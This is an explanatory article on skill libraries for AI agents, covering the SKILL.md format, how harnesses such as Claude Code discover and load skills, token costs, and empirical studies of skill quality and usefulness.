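# Skill libraries for AI agents: how on-demand domain knowledge is loaded, written and evaluated

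## What a skill is and where the idea came from

A skill is a folder of written instructions that an AI agent opens when a task calls for it. The folder always contains a file named SKILL.md, which holds the skill's name, a short description of its purpose, and the instructions. It can also contain scripts, reference documents and templates. Agent Skills, the open standard for the format, describes the purpose as packaging know-how, including the habits of a particular company or team, in a form that many agents can load. The skills available to one agent make up its skill library, which may be a few folders on a laptop or a public registry with a million entries.

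### A form, filled in by an agent

Suppose an office wants an agent to fill in a supplier's PDF registration form according to company rules. Under these rules, the cost centre goes in the box marked "reference", dates start with the day, and the signature box stays empty until someone in finance has seen the form.

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. The model only reads and produces text, so a program around it, called the harness, runs tools, manages files and controls what text reaches the model. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses. A tool is an operation the harness can perform at the model's request, such as reading a file or running a command. To start on the form, the model writes a request to open the PDF, the harness opens it and returns the contents, and the model reads them and writes its next request. *A Comprehensive Survey on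 Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop of observation, reasoning, action and new observation. The model's context is all the text it can see at one moment, and it has a size limit, measured in tokens (pieces of words).

The model in this office lacks both technical ability and local knowledge. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), the post that launched the format, says that its model Claude already understood PDFs well but had limited ability to manipulate them, for example to fill in a form. The model also could not have learned in training that this office writes its cost centre in the "reference" box. Jones makes the same point about teams in general in *Agent Skills* (2026). An agent may know how to do a task without knowing the team's process or what a good result looks like. Zhou and colleagues use the term "procedural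 gap" for what an agent still lacks once it has all the tools it needs, which is knowing when to use each one, how to combine them, what to do when a step fails and how to check the output.

Anthropic's PDF skill covers the technical part. When a session starts, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the context. Once the user asks for the form, the request matches the PDF skill's description, so the model opens that skill's SKILL.md. That file points to forms.md, which the model opens only because this job involves a form. The folder also includes a Python script that extracts the fields from a PDF, and the harness can run it without loading either the script or the PDF into the context. This staged loading is called progressive disclosure. The office would write its own short skill for the cost centre and the signature box.

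### Other ways to supply the procedure

The office could type its rules into the request, which is sensible for a single form. For forty forms, someone would have to supply the rules each time, and a colleague who never saw the prompt wouldn't have them. Anthropic's *Skills explained* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that anyone who keeps typing the same prompt in separate conversations should turn it into a skill.

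An always-loaded instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, removes the retyping, because the harness places it in the context in every session. The file also takes up context in sessions that have nothing to do with forms. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of skills, reports that the median SKILL.md is about 1,200 tokens long, and Anthropic estimates that a skill's name and description take about 100. A company with forty procedures of median length would therefore use about 48,000 tokens per session if it loaded them all. If the procedures were stored as skills, a session would use about 4,000 tokens for the names and descriptions and another 1,200 for the one procedure the agent opens.

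Fine-tuning instead trains the model further on examples, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Li and colleagues object that doing this for every domain is expensive and makes the model less general. Fine-tuned knowledge is also harder to update. If finance changes its rule about the signature box, someone can edit a line in a text file in a minute, whereas a fine-tuned model needs new training, and the result works only in that model. Fine-tuning is still useful for knowledge that people cannot easily put into words, which is where a written skill is weakest.

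Document retrieval (often called "RAG", for retrieval-augmented generation) searches a collection for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the context. Li and colleagues, comparing methods, credit retrieval with being modular and portable between models, but not with supplying procedural guidance or anything executable. That is a little strict, because a page retrieved from the office manual may well describe a procedure. But the page was probably written for people, and it doesn't include a script for reading form fields.

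Tools are the alternative that people most often confuse with skills. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024, gives agents a uniform way to reach outside services such as databases and file stores. An MCP tool might write text into box 12 of the form, but it contains no rule about what belongs there or what to do if the form has only eleven boxes. Anthropic says that MCP provides the connection and a skill provides the instructions for using it, so a company may well want both.

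These boundaries are not sharp. In *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP*, the software developer Willison (2025) reported the complaint that skills are too simple to count as a feature. He partly agreed, because an AGENTS.md file could already instruct an agent to read PDF.md before creating a PDF, which is a manual form of loading on demand. He also observed that anyone could use a skill with Codex or Google's Gemini CLI by pointing the program at the skill folder and telling it to read the file, although neither program then had built-in support for skills. Once the harness has loaded a skill, its instructions are text in the context, like any prompt. The format adds a convention for where skills are stored, how they are described to the agent, and how instructions are packaged with their scripts. It also requires the agent to have a file system and the ability to run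 commands, which Willison considered the biggest difference from earlier schemes such as MCP.

### A wider definition

Researchers use "skill" for much more than folders with a SKILL.md file. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey), analysed 65 papers and proposed a definition meant to cover all of them. A skill is a tuple

S = (C, π, T, R).

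C, the applicability condition, takes the agent's observations and goal and returns 1 if the skill fits and 0 if it does not. The policy π maps the observations and history to the next action, which may be a call to another skill. T, the termination condition, returns 1 when the skill has finished, whether or not it succeeded. R, the interface, consists of the skill's name, parameters and return values.

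Jiang and colleagues argue that each of the four parts is necessary by considering what happens when it is removed. Without C, a skill has no way to trigger its own selection, and without T, its caller has no signal for when to resume. Without R, other programs cannot invoke the skill, and without π, only a label remains. The definition also distinguishes skills from related concepts. A tool makes no decisions of its own, a plan serves one task and then is discarded, a stored memory records what happened but not how to act, and a prompt template has no starting or ending condition.

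A SKILL.md folder fits this definition only loosely. Its description serves as C, though a model has to judge whether the skill applies, and its instructions and scripts serve as π. But the format does not require an author to state when the job is done or to list parameters. Zhou and colleagues' definition is closer to the actual folder: a main instruction document, a set of auxiliary resources, and the conditions under which the skill applies.

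Jiang and colleagues also sort systems by how they package and run skills, and arrive at seven design patterns.

| Pattern | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata-driven disclosure | Short descriptions stay in the context; full instructions load on selection | A poor description leads to the wrong skill, or to none |
| Code as skill | The skill is a program that the agent runs | It breaks when the software it depends on changes |
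| Workflow enforcement | The agent must follow fixed steps, such as writing tests before code | Rigidity |
| Self-evolving library | The system turns its own successful runs into new skills | Quality control |
| Hybrid of text and code | Written instructions sit beside scripts | The text and the code can conflict |
| Meta-skills | Skills create or modify other skills | Errors compound from one generation to the next |
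| Marketplace distribution | Anyone can publish and install packaged skills | Malicious packages |

The patterns are meant to overlap. The median system in the survey uses two, and Claude Code uses four. A separate classification sorts the skills themselves by how they encode a procedure (in natural language, code, a fixed sequence of tool calls, a trained neural network, or a mixture) and by where they operate, which ranges from a single tool to web pages, desktops, software projects and robots. The literature search ran from January 2020 to February 2025, with one later exception, so most of the research behind the taxonomy predates the SKILL.md format.

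### From options to an open standard

Three of the four parts in that definition have close counterparts in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) extended the usual notion of an action to include options, which are policies for acting over a stretch of time, such as picking up an object or going to lunch. An option has a set of situations in which it can start, a policy and a stopping condition, which correspond to C, π and T. Jiang and colleagues see the fourth part, the interface R, as the addition, because it gives a skill a name that an agent or another program can call, whereas a higher-level policy selects among options implicitly. They trace the broader idea back further, to ACT-R and Soar, computer models of human cognition that formalised memory for procedures decades ago.

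Language models made it possible to write the policy as ordinary code or prose. In 2023 Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, wrote its own skills as small programs and kept them in a library that it searched by description.

Anthropic introduced its skill format on 16 October 2025. The company says skills grew out of work on Claude Code, which handled general tasks well but often lacked the procedures that real business work requires. Willison found that the document-creation features Claude had gained in September already ran entirely on skills. Within weeks of the October release, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), developers had published thousands of skills on GitHub and written loaders for rival harnesses, including Codex.

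On 18 December 2025 Anthropic released the format as an open standard, with its own website and GitHub organisation. The next day, in *Agent Skills*, Willison (2025) called the specification "deliciously tiny" and heavily under-specified. He guessed that it would end up with the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that Anthropic had just co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

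On 22 October 2026, Anthropic transferred the skill format to the Agentic AI Foundation, including its name, logo, GitHub organisation and web domain. The foundation also hosts MCP and AGENTS.md, so the main conventions for connecting and instructing agents are now under one organisation (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies maintain the standard as individuals. Anthropic's proposed roadmap suggests that, after a year of use, the standard still lacked versioned releases, a formal process for changes, and security guidance for people who write and install skills.

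### What the adoption figures count

Three figures accompanied the move: more than 70 platforms, 1 million skills and nearly 280 million installations. The platforms are products that have integrated the format, including ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and the code editors Cursor and VS Code. Their number is good evidence that the standard is portable, but it doesn't show how many people on each platform use skills.

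The million skills are the listings on one registry, skills.sh, which the web-hosting company Vercel runs and which reached that total in seven months. Other totals differ widely because they cover different things. Li and colleagues report 2,014,000 skills in the snapshot they took while building SkillsBench, with 1,773,213 from marketplaces, 234,896 from GitHub and other direct sources, and 5,891 from partners. They removed duplicates within each source but not between sources, so a skill listed both on GitHub and in a marketplace counts twice. The number of distinct skills is therefore smaller by an unknown amount.

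In July 2026, Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues collected 3,797,117 SKILL.md files from public GitHub repositories for *GitSkills* (2026) and found 1,877,981 distinct texts among them. Slightly more than half the files were byte-for-byte copies of another file in the collection, since developers commonly reuse a skill by copying its folder. Some of the distinct texts differ from one another by only a word. The collection also excludes private repositories, where companies presumably keep the skills that describe their own procedures.

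Installations are the weakest of the three measures. Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory*, the front page of skills.sh, offers visitors a single command to install a skill, and an installation shows little more than that the skill is now available to an agent. The agent may never open it, and if it does, the work may get better or worse. Installations are also very unevenly distributed. *Vercel counts a million skills in seven months* (2026), an account on the site APIs.io of Vercel's own market report, says the top 375 skills took 62% of installations and the top 1.2% took 94%. That is an average of roughly 460,000 installations for each of the top 375 skills and about 17 for each skill in the bottom 98.8%. Nearly half of the skills on the registry had exactly one installation, which could easily be the author trying it out.

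## How a skill is written: the SKILL.md format and its contents

Agent Skills' *Specification* divides every SKILL.md file into two parts, the frontmatter and the body. The frontmatter is a block of labelled fields between two lines of hyphens, written in YAML, a plain-text notation for settings. The body below it contains the instructions in Markdown, the light formatting common in software documentation. The specification has strict rules for the frontmatter and almost none for the body.

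### A skill for cleaning survey data

Suppose a research office sends out the same questionnaire every year and wants an agent to clean the responses before anyone analyses them. Its SKILL.md might look like this:

```markdown
---
name: clean-survey-data
description: >
  Cleans survey responses exported as CSV or Excel: removes duplicate
  respondents, recodes missing answers and flags impossible values.
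  Use when the user wants to check or prepare questionnaire results,
  even if they never say "survey".
license: CC-BY-4.0
compatibility: Requires Python 3.11+ and pandas
metadata:
  author: research-office
  version: "1.2"
---

Never change the original export. Work on a copy.

1. Run `scripts/check_responses.py` on the copy. It lists duplicate
   respondent numbers and answers outside the permitted range.
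2. Where a respondent appears twice, keep the later complete response.
   If neither is complete, ask the user which to keep.
3. Replace 99 with a blank. It means "refused to answer", except in
   the `age` column, where it is an age.
4. Log every change in a copy of `assets/change-log.csv`.
5. Run the script again and report any problems that remain.

`references/codebook.md` explains each question. Read it if a column
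name is unclear.
```

The standard requires only the first two fields. The `name` can have up to 64 characters, which must be lowercase letters, digits or hyphens. It can't start or end with a hyphen or contain two in a row. It must also match the folder's name, so renaming only the folder makes the skill invalid. Anthropic recommends "-ing" names, such as "Processing PDFs", but accepts others. It advises against vague names like "Helper" and "Utils".

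The `description` can have up to 1,024 characters and should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The one above has about 230.

The other four fields are optional. `license` names a licence or a licence file in the folder. `compatibility`, limited to 500 characters, lists requirements such as a particular product, software package or network access. Most skills don't need it. `metadata` holds any other labelled values the author wants to add. The survey skill's version number goes here because the standard has no version field. `allowed-tools` lists tools the agent may use without asking first, such as Git commands in a skill for managing code. This field is experimental, support varies between harnesses, and it matters mainly for security.

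A small program called skills-ref checks the frontmatter against these rules. It can detect a capital letter in the name, but it can't check whether 99 means "refused to answer".

### The body and the folders

An author can put anything in the body of a SKILL.md file. Agent Skills suggests step-by-step instructions, examples of inputs and outputs, and common edge cases. It also recommends keeping the body under 500 lines and 5,000 tokens and moving longer material into separate files.

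By convention, these files go into `scripts/`, `references/` or `assets/` (for templates, images and data files). SKILL.md should link to each file directly, so that the agent doesn't have to follow links from one reference file to another.

The author still has to decide which parts of the job to put in code. Red Hat's *Building skills for AI agents* recommends scripts for fetching, formatting and validating data, since scripts use few resources and are easy to test. Written instructions suit work that needs judgement or has too many edge cases to list. In the survey skill, a script finds the duplicates because the comparison is mechanical. The choice between two half-finished responses depends on what the office wants, so the instructions tell the agent to ask the user.

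Microsoft (2026) advises skill authors to first run their tasks without the skill, then write down only what the model gets wrong. Agent Skills warns against asking a model to write a skill from its general knowledge, because this tends to produce advice like "handle errors appropriately". It suggests doing a real task with the agent and turning the corrections into a skill. By that standard, the line about 99 is probably the most valuable in the survey skill, because a model could not guess it.

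Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, found something similar in 419 skills that came from very popular repositories and had passed all their automated checks. Their impression from reading the files was that these skills recorded the conventions of a particular project or service and left out general programming knowledge.

### A poor description and a good one

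The office could have written this instead:

```yaml
description: Helps with survey data.
```

skills-ref would accept this line as valid, but the agent has to choose a skill by its description, and this one could mean designing a questionnaire, cleaning the answers or drawing charts. A request to "sort out the responses from the staff questionnaire" shares no words with it. The longer version names the operations and file types, and covers the likely case that a user calls the data something else.

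Agent Skills' *Optimizing skill descriptions* advises authors to describe what the user is trying to achieve and to be "pushy" about listing when the skill applies. Its example description, for a skill that analyses CSV files, includes "clean messy data". An office that installed that skill alongside the survey skill would have two skills that match the same request. Gemini CLI's *Agent Skill best practices* therefore advises against descriptions that overlap with one another or with what the model can already do.

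Since a pushy description can also trigger the skill on the wrong requests, Agent Skills recommends testing it on about 20 realistic requests, roughly half of which should trigger the skill. The useful negative cases are near misses. For the survey skill, "Write ten questions for our staff survey" works well because it shares the key word but needs different work, while a question about the weather is too unrelated to test the description. The skill's author runs each request three times and records the share of runs in which the agent opens the skill. The suggested threshold is one half, so the share should be above that for requests that should trigger the skill and below it for the rest.

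The author then revises the description using about 60% of the requests and picks the version that performs best on the other 40%. Without that split, the author can easily end up with a description that works for the test requests and little else. Agents often skip a skill when a request is simple enough to handle without one, so a failure to trigger doesn't always mean the description is poorly written.

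### What carries over to another harness

The six fields in the specification are portable. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, the Claude Code manual page, lists more than a dozen others that are specific to Claude Code. One, `disable-model-invocation`, lets only a person start the skill. Others choose the model, limit the skill to certain files, or run it in a separate agent. Claude Code also has a notation for the body that runs a command and inserts its output into the instructions before the model reads them. This notation doesn't work in the claude.ai chat or through Anthropic's API.

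claude.ai rejects an uploaded skill with an error if it contains one of the extra fields. This is irritating but probably safer than ignoring the field. If an author had used `disable-model-invocation` so that only a person could start a deployment, a harness that ignored the field without warning would let the model start it.

A skill that works in Claude Code can also be invalid under the standard, because Claude Code treats every field as optional. If the name is missing, it uses the folder's name, and if the description is missing, it uses the first paragraph of the body. Claude Code also accepts `license`, `compatibility` and `metadata` without acting on them, so the survey skill's line about Python 3.11 is useful to a human reader but wouldn't stop Claude Code from loading the skill on a machine without Python.

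Griffiths (2026) tells GitHub users in *Build once, run on any agent* that teams can reuse the files, but that tools and permissions still depend on the host. Any harness that supports the format can open the survey skill's instructions, but the skill's script will run only where the harness can execute Python and has permission to.

### What authors actually write

Most skills are short. Li and colleagues found a median of 1,200 tokens across about 767,000 SKILL.md files, with the middle half between 600 and 2,300 tokens. They estimated tokens from file size, at four bytes per token. Including every other file in the folder raises the median only to about 1,800 tokens, because 60% of skills consist of SKILL.md alone. The largest skill folder takes up more than 1.6 gigabytes.

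Other samples give similar medians. *Agent Skills: A Data-Driven Analysis of Claude Skills* (Ling, Zhong and Huang, 2026) counted tokens directly in about 40,000 skills from the skills.sh registry and found a median of 1,414. About 5% were longer than 5,077 tokens, which puts them over the recommended limit, and the longest had 116,239. *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) found a median of 1,678 tokens for software-engineering skills from the registry and 1,114 for skills that developers keep inside their own projects, possibly because people explain more when they write for strangers.

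Gao and colleagues also checked these skills, about 29,000 in all, against the specification. Nearly all have valid frontmatter and a description of legal length. The commonest slip among the required fields is a name that doesn't match the folder, in 2% of registry skills and 9% of project skills. Authors make much less use of the optional parts:

| Optional part | Registry skills | Project skills |
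|---|---|---|
| `license` | 16% | 9% |
| `compatibility` | 4% | 3% |
| `metadata` | 13% | 10% |
| `allowed-tools` | 15% | 12% |
| `scripts/` folder | 14% | 8% |
| `references/` folder | 31% | 17% |
| `assets/` folder | 5% | 2% |

The survey skill, with a file in each of the three folders, is thus more elaborate than most.

The missing version field makes it hard to tell when a copied skill is out of date. Gao and colleagues traced 2,462 project skills to originals in the registry. Three quarters were nearly word-for-word copies. Among the copies that nobody had edited since copying them, 40% had an original that had changed. The format provides no link from a copy to its source, so an agent may keep following the old procedure and its user will have no warning.

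The closest study of what the body contains is *From Anatomy to Smells* (Hong, Imani and Ahmed, 2026), which examined 238 skills from skills.sh. All were downloaded regularly and came from repositories with at least 8,000 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity. Two of the researchers labelled each section under a second-level heading and found 13 broad kinds of content, divided into 44 narrower ones. Three quarters of the skills have a section on the task itself, and half set out steps. Of all the skills, 64% have an introduction, 57% point to commands, files or background knowledge, and 39% give rules for the agent.

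About 23% of skills have a section in the body on when to use the skill. This section is harmless as a reminder, but the agent reads it only after choosing the skill, so it can't make up for a vague description.

Advice on checking the work is much less common. Hong and colleagues found a review checklist in 13% of skills, instructions for running tests in 9% and error handling in 19%. Gao and colleagues found higher rates in 180 skills spread evenly over the branches of software engineering, but still only a third explained how to verify the output, and half dealt with failures. The higher rates may be partly because they counted passages anywhere in the file, not just whole sections.

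### Skill smells

Programmers use the term "code smell" for a feature of code that suggests poor quality, even if the program runs. Hong and colleagues applied the idea to skills. They searched Google for best practices on writing skills, reviewed the top 50 results and kept 29. From these they extracted 26 recommendations, settling disagreements between sources by majority vote. They defined each skill smell as the opposite of a recommendation, so "include a validation step" became the smell No Validation Step.

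| Smell | What it means | Share of 238 skills |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalization Loophole | Nothing discourages the agent from talking itself out of a required step | 94% |
| Buried Gotchas | Important warnings don't stand out | 81% |
| Never Asks Human | The agent has no way to request feedback | 77% |
| No Validation Step | The agent produces its output without checking it | 69% |
| Series of Commands | The skill fixes the exact steps and their order | 62% |
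| Confusing Skill Description | The purpose, the occasion for use or the keywords are missing | 32% |
| Unclear Skill Name | The name doesn't convey what the skill does | 17% |

One of their examples of an unclear name is `dig`, a skill for looking up the documentation of software libraries. Another skill, `bench`, has the description "Run benchmark and analyze PDF parsing performance", which leaves out when to use the skill and what input it expects. Their example of Series of Commands is a spreadsheet skill that explains the commands for inserting a row, argument by argument.

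Their detector found at least one smell in 237 of the 238 skills, and an average of 10.5 per skill. One smell, Rationalization Loophole, appeared in 94% of the skills. Having a smell doesn't necessarily make a skill bad, because 20 of the 26 smells are for missing content, and a short skill will lack some of it because it is short. The survey skill would probably have at least two, since it neither argues against skipping steps nor provides a way to track progress, but a five-step job may not need either.

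The detector, which uses a language model for 21 of the smells, also makes mistakes. When the researchers compared its answers with their own labels for 53 files, about one in five of its positive findings was wrong. These errors affect the average more than the headline figure, because the researchers themselves found Rationalization Loophole in 52 of the 53 files.

In a much larger survey, Zhang and colleagues ran 31 automated checks on 138,133 public skills and found a defect in 91.8%. They report that 89.3% violate the official specification, whereas Gao and colleagues measured near-perfect compliance, because the two teams define a violation differently. Gao and colleagues separated the specification's mandatory rules from its recommendations. Zhang and colleagues also count breaches of recommendations, and some of their checks go beyond the specification. One of the most common defects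 they found, in 44% of files, is a top heading that repeats the skill's name, which wastes a few tokens but isn't forbidden by the specification. Zhang and colleagues warn against reading their result as "92% of skills are broken".

The most common defect in descriptions is more serious. In 52% of skills, the description doesn't indicate when to use the skill. Missing descriptions seem to be rare, although estimates conflict. *SkillReducer* (2026) reports that 26.4% of 55,315 skills on GitHub have no description, while Zhang and colleagues report 1.9% and Gao and colleagues report under 1%. Zhang and colleagues' figure is the safer guide because they had the larger sample and didn't filter out unpopular repositories.

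The guidelines also contradict one another. Hong and colleagues treat a description that isn't in the third person as a smell, while Agent Skills recommends the imperative "Use this skill when..." over "This skill does...". Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping descriptions under 250 characters, but the CSV description that Agent Skills gives as a good example has almost 300. The specification recommends at most 5,000 tokens for the body, while Hong and colleagues set their threshold at 5,000 words, which is a good deal longer. Only one of their 238 skills exceeded that threshold.

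### Whether breaking a guideline lowers performance

Hong and colleagues say it is an open question how individual smells affect an agent's performance. They argue that smells deserve attention by analogy with earlier research on prompts and agents, which found, for instance, that irrelevant text makes models reason worse and that planning and self-checking help. The analogy is reasonable, but it can't show which of the 26 smells matter in a skill, or how much.

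Zhang and colleagues directly tested one group of defects by running a keyword search over the descriptions of 20,000 skills and measuring how often a query about a skill returned that skill first. Skills with sound descriptions came first 88.5% of the time, and skills with defective ones 82.6%. When the queries used only the skill's name and file path, the figures fell to 26.7% and 24.3%. Bad descriptions therefore make skills somewhat harder to find by keyword. In Claude Code and similar harnesses, a language model chooses the skill, and it may cope better with poor wording. The test also did not measure how the defects affect the work done after a skill is found.

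*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the question. For each of 23 tasks, the researchers took five relevant skills from public marketplaces and had agents attempt the task with each one, using three combinations of model and harness. In 27 of the 69 resulting comparisons, the five skills led to different pass rates.

One task required the agent to put laboratory results into consistent units and remove incomplete records. The task didn't supply the units, so the agent had to infer them from whether each value was physiologically plausible. The skill ranked highest for relevance, `medical-unit-converter`, could convert a value only if the agent already knew its unit. Another skill, `clinical-data-cleaner`, included the plausible ranges and a rule for incomplete rows. Only the second skill covered the hard part of the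 task, and a check on headings or description length would not reveal that difference.

A second case relevant to the advice against over-prescription is an exam-scheduling task whose skills favoured integer programming, an exact optimisation method. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, running in Codex, solved the task in all three attempts without the skills and ran out of time in all three with them. In one of the timed-out attempts, it corrected an error in its formulation and then spent the remaining time debugging the search. GPT-5.5, also running in Codex, passed all three attempts with the same skills. When its solver process stopped in one of them, it switched to a simpler method that the task allowed. A rigid procedure can evidently hurt a model that has trouble carrying it out, though this is a single task with three attempts per model.

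Cheng and colleagues derived 17 authoring practices from comparisons like these, such as keeping the acceptance criteria fixed when the method changes and specifying which changes require the agent to check the final file again. A language model proposed the patterns from successful and failed runs, and two of the researchers checked them against the evidence. These practices are more closely tied to results than advice collected from the web is, but the skills in each comparison differed in many ways at once. None of the three studies removed just one smell from a skill and reran the same tasks, which would show whether that smell affects results.

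## How an agent finds and loads a skill

A skill affects the work only if the agent opens it. Suppose the research office has installed its survey-cleaning skill alongside 49 others, and a colleague types, "Can you sort out the responses from the staff questionnaire?" The harness controls which skills the model can see, and the model usually chooses among them, but the user can bypass that choice by naming a skill.

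### Before the request

When a session starts, the harness searches for skills without involving the model. Agent Skills' guide *How to add skills support to your agent* recommends searching the current project and the user's home directory for folders that contain a SKILL.md file. The harness records each skill's name, description and location.

An agent finds only the skills stored in places it searches. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's cloud sessions don't read the skills folder on the user's computer, so a scheduled cloud task can't find a skill stored only there. When a project skill and a personal skill have the same name, Agent Skills describes it as a universal convention that the project skill overrides the personal one, but Claude Code does the reverse. In Claude Code, if an office adds an improved `clean-survey-data` skill to a project, an employee with an old personal copy will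 keep running that copy.

A stray colon in a skill's description can prevent the model from finding the skill. The line `description: Use this skill when: the user has survey data` is invalid YAML because of the second colon. Claude Code still loads the skill but discards its frontmatter, including the description the model needs to find the skill. A person can still call it by name.

The list of names and descriptions then goes into the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's request) or into the description of a tool for opening skills. The list comes with a one- or two-sentence instruction for the model to load a skill when a task matches its description.

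Claude Code limits this list to about 1% of the model's context window. If the list is too long, Claude Code keeps every name but drops descriptions, starting with the skills the agent uses least. In a 200,000-token window, the limit is about 2,000 tokens, while fifty entries of 100 tokens need 5,000. A survey skill used once a year would be among the first to lose its description. The model might still recognise the job from the name `clean-survey-data`, but not from a name like `dig`. With a million-token window, all fifty descriptions fit, and users can also raise the limit.

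### The model's choice

The model now compares the request with the list. According to Agent Skills, most harnesses rely on the model's judgement and do no keyword matching themselves. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla et al., 2026) describes two ways of opening the chosen skill. In Claude Code and the open-source harness OpenCode, the model calls a special tool with the skill's name. In Codex and Pi, another open-source harness, the model reads the SKILL.md file like any other file. The special tool takes more work to build, but it lets the harness reject names that don't exist, ask the user for permission and count how often each skill is used.

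Some harnesses also restrict which skills an agent can load. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026), a catalogue of design patterns, distinguishes systems that activate skills by rule from systems in which the agent proposes a skill and the software permits or refuses it. Claude Code's `paths` field sets an activation rule. The office could use it to make the survey skill load automatically only when the agent is working on files in a `surveys` folder.

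If the model finds no matching skill, it will probably clean the data anyway, using its own method. No error message appears, and the spreadsheet may look tidy even though the model has treated every 99 as a real answer. Lee and colleagues point out that you can tell whether the agent opened the relevant skill only from the record of its tool calls, not from the finished task.

The need for a skill may also arise after the model has made its choice. If the colleague had asked for a report on staff morale, the agent would not have known that the data needed cleaning until it opened the file and found duplicate respondents. *Imagine Before Acting* (2026) attributes some missed skills to this problem. A new subtask sets a goal, but a skill's description covers what the skill can do, so the agent may not connect the two even when it has already retrieved the right skill.

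Loading a skill that doesn't fit the task wastes tokens and can lead the agent to follow the wrong procedure. If a skill triggers too often, Anthropic recommends making its description more specific or turning off automatic use.

The more skills a job needs, the less likely an agent is to open all of them. Lee and colleagues calculate that if an agent has a 60% chance of opening each of four necessary skills, it will open all four only 13% of the time (0.6⁴). This assumes that the four choices are independent and that the agent never goes back for a skill it missed.

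### From instructions to work

Once the model has chosen the survey skill, the harness adds the body of SKILL.md to the conversation. The model then runs the checking script and, if a column name is unclear, opens the codebook. SKILL.md gives the script's path as `scripts/check_responses.py`, relative to the skill's folder, but the agent is normally working in the project's folder, so the command will fail unless the harness tells the model where the skill is. Agent Skills also advises harness developers to let the model read a skill's files without asking the user each time, since a skill with several references would otherwise produce repeated permission requests.

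A skill can use Claude Code's notation for inserting a command's output. If the command returns an error, Claude Code cancels the load, and the model receives none of the skill's instructions.

The model can also read a skill and not follow it. Li and colleagues report that in some harnesses agents acknowledge a skill's content but then don't use it. For a rule that must hold every time, Anthropic recommends a hook, a command that the harness runs automatically at a set point, such as before each file edit. The survey skill's rule against changing the original export would suit a hook, because the protection would then not depend on the model following the rule.

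An agent is more likely to lose a skill's instructions in a long session. When a conversation approaches the context limit, many harnesses replace older messages with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary might record that the agent is cleaning survey data but omit the rule that 99 is a valid age. The agent would then continue without that rule, and the user would have no sign of the change. Agent Skills therefore recommends that harnesses exempt skill instructions from compaction.

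After compaction, Claude Code restores the first 5,000 tokens of each skill, up to 25,000 tokens in total, starting with the most recently used. About twenty skills of median length would fit, but only five that reach the 5,000-token maximum. Anything past the first 5,000 tokens is lost until someone invokes the skill again, so Anthropic tells authors to put the most important instructions near the top. Claude Code also doesn't reread an opened skill on later turns, so if the office corrects SKILL.md halfway through the job, the agent will keep working from the old text unless it invokes the skill again.

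### What fifty skills cost

A name and description take up about 100 tokens and a median body 1,200, so the office's fifty skills take up 6,200 tokens in a session that opens one of them (50 × 100 + 1,200), against 60,000 if the harness loads every body (50 × 1,200). Loading on demand uses fewer tokens unless the agent opens 46 or more skills in one session. A single skill that the agent opens in a fraction p of sessions takes up 100 + 1,200p tokens on average, compared with 1,200 if the harness always loads the body. The two are equal when p is about 92%, so always loading the body saves tokens only for a skill the agent opens in nearly every session. This calculation leaves out the extra step of opening the skill and the harm when the agent doesn't open a skill it should have.

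The price difference is noticeable even for small jobs. In a pilot by Lee and colleagues, the median Claude Code session with Sonnet 5.5, adding one feature to a small web server, cost 15 cents. At the prices they used, sending 60,000 tokens for the first time also costs 15 cents, and each later request in the session adds 1.2 cents, because the provider charges less for text it has recently processed. Sending 6,200 tokens costs about 1.6 cents the first time and adds about 0.1 cents to each later request.

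Whether 5,000 tokens of descriptions is a lot depends on the harness. Lee and colleagues sent each harness a trivial prompt in an empty folder and counted the tokens in the first request to Sonnet 5.5. Claude Code's request contained 19,434 tokens and Pi's contained 2,300, mostly system prompts and tool definitions. The office's fifty descriptions would add about a quarter to Claude Code's first request and more than triple Pi's.

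### On demand or always loaded?

The most direct published comparison is Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, from January 2026. Vercel, which develops the web framework Next.js, tested agents on features of version 16 that were too new to be in the models' training data. The agent passed 53% of the tests without documentation and the same share with the documentation in a skill, which it never opened in 56% of cases. When AGENTS.md included an instruction to use the skill, the agent used it more than 95% of the time and passed 79% of the tests. When AGENTS.md contained an index of the documentation and there was no skill, the agent passed every test.

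Failure to open the skill can't explain most of the last gap, from 79% to 100%. Vercel suspects the order of work was partly responsible. An agent told it "MUST" invoke the skill tended to read the documentation first and neglect the existing project. In one test, it wrote the new page correctly but missed a necessary change to the configuration file. Telling it to explore the project first and then invoke the skill worked better, but it is a little worrying that so much depended on the wording.

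The winning AGENTS.md was also a form of on-demand loading. It was 8 kilobytes, or roughly 2,000 tokens, and listed where to find each documentation file, which the agent opened as needed. The agent started with an index of the whole documentation, whereas with the skill it started with only a short description. The file also included an instruction to rely on the documentation over what the agent remembered from training. The test is good evidence for a detailed index that the agent always sees, but it doesn't show that loading fifty complete procedures would work as well. The test was also probably small, since all the pass rates match fractions of 19, so each task may have been worth about five percentage points.

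Later results from Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* suggest that the benefit of AGENTS.md wasn't specific to one model. In a run of 21 tasks in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code improved from 71% to 100% with the file, and GPT 5.4 in Codex improved from 86% to 95%. The table has no column for skills, so the results don't show whether newer models have become better at opening them.

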